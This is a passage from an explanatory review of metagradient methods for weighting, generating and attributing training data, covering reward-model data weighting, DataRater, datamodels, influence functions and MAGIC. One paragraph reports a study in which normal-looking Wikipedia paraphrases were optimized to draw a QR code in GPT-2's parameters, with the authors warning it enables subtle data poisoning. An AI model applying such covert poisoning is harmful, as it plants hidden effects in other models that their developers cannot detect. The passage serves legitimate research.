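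With individual weights, the loss on held-out science and coding pairs was 0.578. The best alternative dropped the 10% of examples that scored lowest under TRAK, a method for estimating the influence of training examples, and reached 0.619. A model that gives both responses the same score has a loss of 0.693. The geometric mean probability of the preferred response was about 56% with individual weights and 54% with the best alternative, so the improvement is real but modest. The weighted model had the lowest loss on all four training sets tested, by 0.025 to 0.041.

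A developer could also train directly on the target examples instead of using them to set weights. Driss and colleagues tested this with several fixed budgets of science and coding pairs. For each budget, the best option was to use 250 pairs as the target set and add the rest to the training data.

The target can be a measure that wouldn't work as a training loss. In another experiment, the researchers ranked chatbots by the reward model's average score for their responses and compared that ranking with one from human votes. They chose weights to make the two rankings agree, using a smooth approximation of rank because true ranks have no useful derivative. The table gives the rank correlation, which is 1 when the order is identical. The last column comes from repeated tests on held-out chatbots.

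| Training method | Main test | Median of nine splits |
|---|---|---|
| Preference loss, no weights | 0.541 | 0.83 |
| Preference loss, weights chosen to lower that loss | 0.565 | 0.88 |
| Preference loss, weights chosen for ranking | 0.625 | 0.95 |
| Ranking loss, no weights | 0.325 | not tested |

Training on the preference loss and using the ranking only to choose weights worked best, and training directly for the ranking worked worst. With the preference loss, the model can learn from every pair, and the weights direct that learning towards the ranking.

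Overfitting appeared here too. When the target was a set of 3,000 expert-level prompts, the first few updates helped on new examples, but later ones made the model worse. The seven researchers also have a stake in the results. Three, including Ilyas, are affiliated with a company called Hiddenweights, and the other four with Arena, which supplied the votes and runs the ranking that the last experiment tried to reproduce.

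### Generating new training data

Metagradients can also guide a model that writes training data. Words can't be adjusted by tiny amounts as pixels can, so *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target* (Thrush, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a generator, based on the language model Llama 3.2, that paraphrases Wikipedia articles. A second model trains on the paraphrases. Each paraphrase's reward depends on its metagradient, which measures how much a chosen measurement of the second model would improve if that paraphrase had slightly more weight in training. The generator then becomes more likely to write paraphrases like those with high rewards. Without metagradients, each training run would give only one reward for the whole dataset.

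To test how precise this control could be, Thrush and colleagues tried to draw a QR code inside GPT-2. They treated a square of 21 × 21 parameters in its output layer as pixels, each black or white depending on whether training raised or lowered its value. They updated the generator 200 times, using 98,304 paraphrases each time. When GPT-2 trained on the final paraphrases in the ordinary way, the changes in these parameters formed a scannable QR code. They ran this experiment only once because of its cost.

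In a smaller version, which drew the number 67 in a 6 × 7 grid of parameters, the paraphrases still looked like normal rewrites of Wikipedia. Someone reading the data would be unlikely to notice its purpose, and the researchers warn that attackers could use the technique for subtle data poisoning.

### How much of a run must be differentiated?

Many older methods save compute by estimating an example's effect after only one training step. With plain gradient descent, this reduces to checking whether the example's gradient points the same way as the target's. These methods ignore how later training might change the example's effect.

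Driss and colleagues compared differentiating through a full training run with differentiating through a single step, using 30,000 preference pairs and a full run of 234 steps. The full-run version took more compute, but after four or more passes it reached lower losses than any method that used less compute, including the one-step version. Each pair appeared once per pass, so both versions changed each pair's weight once per pass, and the main difference between them was how many training steps the derivative covered. They also report that performance fell significantly when segments shrank to a few steps, while segments of 5 to 10% of a run worked well.

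Thrush and colleagues compared 1, 8 and 96 steps in the smaller drawing experiment, keeping the total number of paraphrases the same. They always tested the result by training GPT-2 for 96 steps. Only the 96-step version drew the number perfectly, and it needed a second attempt with different articles. More steps generally made progress steadier, but the number of steps was only weakly related to the final result. In another experiment, to shrink the parameters of the output layer, the one-step version stopped improving early.

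The optimizer made a bigger difference than the number of steps. When the second model trained with plain gradient descent instead of Adam, the method failed at every number of steps tried. With Adam, even one step taught the generator to write in German, Spanish, French or Italian, although its instructions never mentioned translation. The researchers also tested that result after one step, so there was less to gain from using more steps.

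The best evidence for short sweeps comes from Google DeepMind. In *DataRater*, Calian, Farquhar and colleagues (2025) trained a 50-million-parameter network to score pretraining text. They differentiated through only two updates at a time, after finding that four or eight gave very similar results. Filtering with these scores let a 1-billion-parameter model match ordinary training with up to 46.6% less compute, including the compute for filtering but not for training the scorer. Training the scorer took about 58% as much compute as training one such model, so a developer would need to reuse it to save compute overall.

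The savings came on poorly filtered datasets, and the gains were minor on C4, which was already clean. The text with the lowest scores included wrongly encoded characters, scanning errors and long runs of blank space. Such text is probably harmful at any point in training, which could explain why two steps were enough to identify it. Drawing a precise pattern in a model's parameters depends on the combined effect of many updates, so considering more training steps is more likely to help there.

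One-step methods can also fail because their gradients are noisy. In *On the Difficulty of Learning a Meta-network for Training Data Selection*, Du, Zhao and Li (2026) trained image classifiers on a mixture of real and synthetic images, using a small network to weight the examples. A standard one-step method averaged 68.8% accuracy, compared with 68.3% with no selection. When the weighting network worked from raw pixels, the average was 68.2%.

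They found that the gradient used to train the weighting network had roughly a tenth of the signal-to-noise ratio of the classifier's own gradient. Part of the cause is that examples compete with each other. Raising one example's weight raises the standard the others have to meet, so a few examples come to dominate the batch, and the next gradient depends heavily on which ones they are. Larger batches reduced the problem. With batches of 1,024 and more informative inputs, such as how closely an image resembles the validation data, average accuracy rose to 73.8%, still using one-step gradients, compared with 71.0% for batches of 64. Some of the failures blamed on short sweeps may therefore be due to small batches or poor inputs.

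Larger batches may not be a complete solution. *Scalable, Transferable Meta-network for Data Selection Requires a Different Loss* (Du, Li and Yang, 2026), a follow-up on language-model data, found that adding a selection network to existing methods led to unstable optimization and poor generalization. It proposes replacing the objective.

The sweep's timing within the run may matter as well as its length. *LESSER* (2026), which selects fine-tuning data using only the gradients of a model's output layer, found that most of the improvement in target loss came early in training. An early effect is not surprising, because LESSER scores examples on the model before fine-tuning. But Engstrom and colleagues measure every candidate near the end of the run, so they could miss examples that are most useful at the beginning.

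## How does this relate to datamodels and training-data attribution?

Training-data attribution addresses a question close to the one behind data selection, namely how a model would have behaved if its developer had trained it on different data. *How to sketch a learning algorithm* (Gunn, 2026) gives the example of a model whose output resembles the work of an artist in its training data. The developer could retrain without the artist's work to find out whether it caused the resemblance, but every such question would need its own training run. Attribution methods try to predict the result of retraining instead.

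### Datamodels

Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, made these predictions by first retraining a great many times. They trained networks on random subsets of the data, recorded each network's output on a test example, and fitted a simple function that predicts the output from the list of examples in the subset S:

g(S) = b₀ + Σ b_i, for every example i in S

The coefficient b_i estimates how much the output changes when the training set includes example i. A prediction probably doesn't depend on every training example, so the fit also penalizes large coefficients, which pushes many of them to zero.

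Fitting datamodels for CIFAR-10 required training 300,000 small networks on random halves of the training set. At 17 seconds per network on an A100 graphics processor, the training takes about 1,400 hours, although the same networks can be used for every test image. The datamodels' predictions correlated above 0.99 with the average output of networks trained on new random halves. For about half of the test images, the datamodels also identified fewer than 200 training images, or 0.4% of the total, whose removal made retrained networks misclassify the test image.

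Few developers could afford this for a large model. A datamodel also describes how a training procedure behaves on average over its random choices, so we can't use it to determine how one particular network would have turned out.

### Using the slope at the full dataset

An influence function replaces the thousands of training runs with a derivative. It starts from the full dataset, where every data weight w_i is 1, and extends a straight line from there:

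predicted f(w) = f(1, …, 1) + Σ (w_i − 1) × ∂f/∂w_i

Removing an example changes its weight from 1 to 0, so the predicted change is minus that example's derivative. For a group of examples, the predicted change is minus the sum of their derivatives.

The derivatives used in attribution are the metagradient with respect to the data weights. Attribution uses this metagradient once, to predict the result of moving data weights all the way to zero, whereas metagradient descent recomputes it after every update and so can recover from a poor prediction.

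In the two-example calculation, the measurement with both examples present was 0.8192 and the metagradient was (−0.1792, −0.64). The table compares the metagradient's predictions with the results of retraining and with a linear datamodel fitted to all four retrained values without a penalty.

| Training set | Retraining | Metagradient | Datamodel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both examples | 0.8192 | 0.8192 | 0.7795 |
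| Second only | 1.0225 | 0.9984 | 1.0621 |
| First only | 1.6381 | 1.4592 | 1.6777 |
| Neither | 2.0000 | 1.6384 | 1.9603 |

The metagradient's predictions get worse as more of the dataset is removed, while the datamodel's predictions are off by about 0.04 however much is removed, because its fit balances the errors across all the subsets.

When we remove the first example, the metagradient's prediction is too low by 0.024. Part of the error comes from the measurement, a squared distance that rises more steeply as the parameter falls further below 2. The rest comes from training, because the example pulls the parameter towards 1 in the first step and so pulls it less in the second. The derivative at full weight reflects this weaker pull, so it understates the example's total contribution. If we halve the example's weight instead of removing it, the error falls to about 0.006, roughly a quarter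 as much, because the error of a straight-line prediction grows approximately with the square of the change.

### The inverse-Hessian formula

Most earlier methods approximate the influence function by implicit differentiation. Suppose training finds the parameters θ* that minimize the total training loss. The gradient of that loss is then zero at θ*. If an example's weight changes slightly, the minimum moves to wherever the gradient is zero again, and this condition gives the derivative:

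∂f/∂w_i = −∇φ(θ*) · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓ(x_i)

Here φ is the final measurement, ℓ(x_i) is the loss on example i, and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the total training loss. The formula depends only on the final model, not on the path training took. It works well for models such as logistic regression, whose loss is bowl-shaped with a single minimum.

Neural networks don't meet these conditions. Their loss is not bowl-shaped, training often stops before reaching a minimum, and H may have no inverse. As Engstrom and colleagues point out, the formula is then no longer guaranteed to be correct. It can even get the sign wrong. In the two-example problem, training would eventually settle at 2, where extra weight on the first example lowers the parameter towards 1, at a rate of 0.5 per unit of weight. But after two steps the parameter is still below 1, so the same extra weight raises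 it, at a rate of 0.14.

The formula also can't handle learning rates, because they don't appear in the loss.

The size of H is another obstacle. For a model with 125 million parameters, it has about 1.6 × 10^16 entries, so researchers have developed several ways around computing it:

- TRAK, by Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, treats the network as a linear model whose inputs are the network's own gradients. It compresses these gradients with random projections and applies a standard formula for logistic regression, averaging over several trained networks. In their tests it could match datamodels with 100 to 1,000 times less computing time.
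- EK-FAC keeps the inverse-Hessian formula but approximates H using much smaller matrices that are easy to invert.
- SOURCE, an approximate unrolling method, works backwards through the training run in a few large segments. It treats the curvature of the loss and each example's gradient as constant within a segment.

Methods that follow the training run can also be inaccurate because they assume the wrong optimizer. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that existing methods often assume plain gradient descent, even for models trained with AdamW, a variant of Adam. When one such method was changed to account for AdamW, the correlation between its predictions and the true effects rose from 0.43 to 0.83 for GPT-2 at a typical learning rate. REPLAY avoids this problem because it differentiates the updates the optimizer actually made.

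### MAGIC

In April 2025, Ilyas and Engstrom introduced MAGIC, which uses REPLAY to compute the influence function exactly. They also proposed a different target for attribution. If a developer trains twice on the same data with different random seeds, the two models will differ, and no attribution method can explain that difference by the data. The expected squared error of any prediction therefore has two parts:

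expected error = (prediction − average output)² + variance of the output across seeds

In single-model attribution, the developer fixes every random choice, as REPLAY requires, so there is no variance between training runs on the same data. The task is to predict how this specific model would have turned out if it had been trained on different data.

Ilyas and Engstrom measured accuracy with the linear datamodeling score (LDS). To compute it, researchers choose many random groups of training examples, retrain the model without each group, and record its output on a test example. They compute the rank correlation between the true and predicted outputs, and average it over test examples. A score of 1 means the predictions rank the retrained models correctly, and 0 means no relationship.

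When a random 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images were removed, MAGIC had a linear datamodeling score (LDS) of 0.96, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. For Gemma-2B, fine-tuned on instructions, it scored 0.97, while the earlier methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC also accurately predicted how much the model's output would change, which the LDS doesn't measure. The predictions of TRAK and EK-FAC were so far off in size that the researchers had to rescale them to plot them on the same graph.

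Some of the gap probably comes from the choice of test. TRAK averages over several networks to predict typical behavior, so it isn't designed to predict how a single run differs from it.

An independent group has reproduced the main result. Quirke and colleagues, mostly at the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, released the first open-source implementation of MAGIC in their Bergson library in June 2026. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, largely following Ilyas and Engstrom's setup, and compared four methods on 50 test examples using 400 retrained models. TrackStar is an influence-function method that compresses gradients to handle very large datasets.

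| Method | LDS |
|---|---|
| MAGIC | 0.98 |
| SOURCE | 0.39 |
| EK-FAC | 0.26 |
| TrackStar | 0.18 |

### How far the predictions hold

MAGIC becomes less accurate as more data is removed because, as in the two-example problem, it has to extend a straight line further from the full dataset. How quickly its accuracy falls depends on the training run. Chen and colleagues measured its accuracy again in September 2026, using 300 retrained models for each fraction removed.

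| Training run | 1% removed | 5% removed |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| GPT-2-style model, fine-tuned on short stories | 0.995 | 0.996 |

The fine-tuned model shows no decline at 5%. This fits the earlier finding that networks starting from pretrained weights are much more stable, though the fine-tuning set had only 2,048 examples.

A higher learning rate also makes the linear approximation worse, because each step is larger, and a longer run accumulates more of these errors. For a small network trained on handwritten digits, the estimates from Deng and colleagues' corrected method had a correlation of 0.79 with the true effects at a learning rate of 0.00001, but only 0.21 at 0.001. They did not test MAGIC, and they measured the effect of leaving an example out of a single step instead of the whole run.

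MAGIC has worked poorly on long training runs from scratch. *MathaMAGICal*, a November 2026 study, used Bergson to attribute the arithmetic ability of small language models trained from scratch. In the 86-million-parameter model, the sensitivity grew by 0.4 to 0.5% at each of the 30,518 backward steps until it overflowed, leaving almost 45% of the scores infinite or undefined. Capping the sensitivity during the backward sweep made every score finite, but the LDS was only 0.22 for one seed and 0.17 for another. With 12 retrained models per seed, neither result is distinguishable from chance.

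MAGIC did much better when it was applied to only 100 training steps at a time, starting from a saved state. In a 152-million-parameter model, the LDS was at least 0.86 in all four windows tested and at least 0.99 in three of them. Comparing gradients at a single saved state, without differentiating through any steps, gave scores near zero. But attribution over a short window can't measure the effect of anything the model learned before it.

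Making training smoother can extend the range over which MAGIC works. Bergson's *MAGIC Attribution* guide recommends larger batches and clipped gradients, among other changes, and says much of the advice is about managing spikes in the training loss. Ilyas and Engstrom suggest training normally for a few hundred steps and attributing only the later steps, which again leaves out the earliest data. But smoothing can also interfere with learning. In *MathaMAGICal*, the 86-million-parameter model solved none of the 200 test problems when trained with stronger damping in the optimizer, compared with 189 under ordinary training.

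### The cost of many questions

MAGIC needs the compute of three to five training runs per metagradient. That is modest for one model output, since a single metagradient predicts how removing any group of training examples would affect it. But attributing all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images separately, with one backward sweep each, would take as much compute as 30,000 to 50,000 training runs. The compute needed for TRAK and EK-FAC stays roughly constant as the number of test examples grows. According to Bergson's documentation, EK-FAC and TrackStar take about as much compute as one to two training runs and typically reach correlations of 0.1 to 0.5.

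Chen and colleagues, including Ilyas, tried to reduce the number of sweeps. Because differentiation is linear, one sweep can compute the metagradient of any weighted sum of test losses. Their SPELL algorithm chooses a few informative sums and estimates each test example's metagradient from them. With 100 sweeps for 500 test examples, it reached an LDS of 0.45 on CIFAR-10 and 0.55 on the short stories with 1% of the data removed. A separate sweep for each of the 500 examples gave 0.91 and 0.995. SPELL gets about half the score with a fifth of the sweeps, but each of its sweeps also needs an extra forward-mode pass.

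MAGIC also requires access to the full training setup and data, but many developers of open-weight models release only the final parameters. Outsiders can therefore use it on their own fine-tuning of such a model, but not on the original training.

### Groups of related examples

Datamodels and influence functions both assume that the effect of removing a group of examples is the sum of the effects of removing each one. In the two-example problem, removing one example raises the measurement by 0.20 and removing the other raises it by 0.82, which add up to 1.02. Removing both raises it by 1.18, so no pair of additive scores can reproduce all three results.

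Gunn argues that this assumption may fail in the cases people care about most. The LDS removes examples at random, but an artist's works resemble each other. If a dataset contains two copies of a picture, removing either one may change little because the other remains, but removing both could change a lot. More computation can't fix this error, which comes from the linear approximation itself.

Quirke and colleagues tested one kind of targeted removal, using MAGIC to score individual tokens (the short pieces of text a language model processes) by their effect on a 7-billion-parameter model's knowledge of biosecurity. Retraining without the most influential 10% of tokens raised the loss on a biosecurity test by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed 10% at random. So the selected tokens mattered jointly, but this doesn't show that the sum of their scores would have predicted the size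 of the effect.

*MathaMAGICal* has a less encouraging result. Worked arithmetic examples had an average score near zero because helpful and harmful ones largely cancelled out. Yet when the researchers removed all of them and continued training for eight passes over the data, the model solved none of the 200 test problems, compared with 148 after removing the same amount of data at random. The scores came from much shorter training windows, so this isn't a direct test of additivity, but it does show that a small average score isn't evidence that a whole category of data is unimportant.

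Gunn's proposed alternative also uses higher-order derivatives, which capture how examples interact. It computes them along random directions through the whole training run and stores the results, so a user can later choose both the measurement and the examples to remove. With MAGIC, the user has to choose the measurement before the backward sweep. The alternative's prediction error can be made as small as desired, but halving it takes about four times as much computation. This guarantee assumes that higher-order effects shrink quickly enough, which Gunn has checked only in small experiments with microgpt, a minimal language model.

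### One run or the average over runs

Single-model attribution is the right tool for explaining why a particular model behaves as it does, but a developer choosing data for a future model wants to know which data usually helps. Ilyas and Engstrom say the developer can average MAGIC scores over several seeds.

The average may need many runs. *MathaMAGICal* compared scores for the same blocks of text across different seeds, batch sizes and optimizers, and found rank correlations between −0.01 and 0.09. If 0.09 were typical, two separate ten-run averages would have a correlation of only about 0.5, by the standard formula for averaging noisy measurements. Each ten-run average would take as much compute as 30 to 50 ordinary training runs and would cover only one test output.

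Broader patterns were more consistent across runs. Worked examples and simple arithmetic facts were repeatedly overrepresented among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks. A developer could therefore learn from one run which kinds of data the model is most sensitive to, even if individual examples would rank differently in the next.
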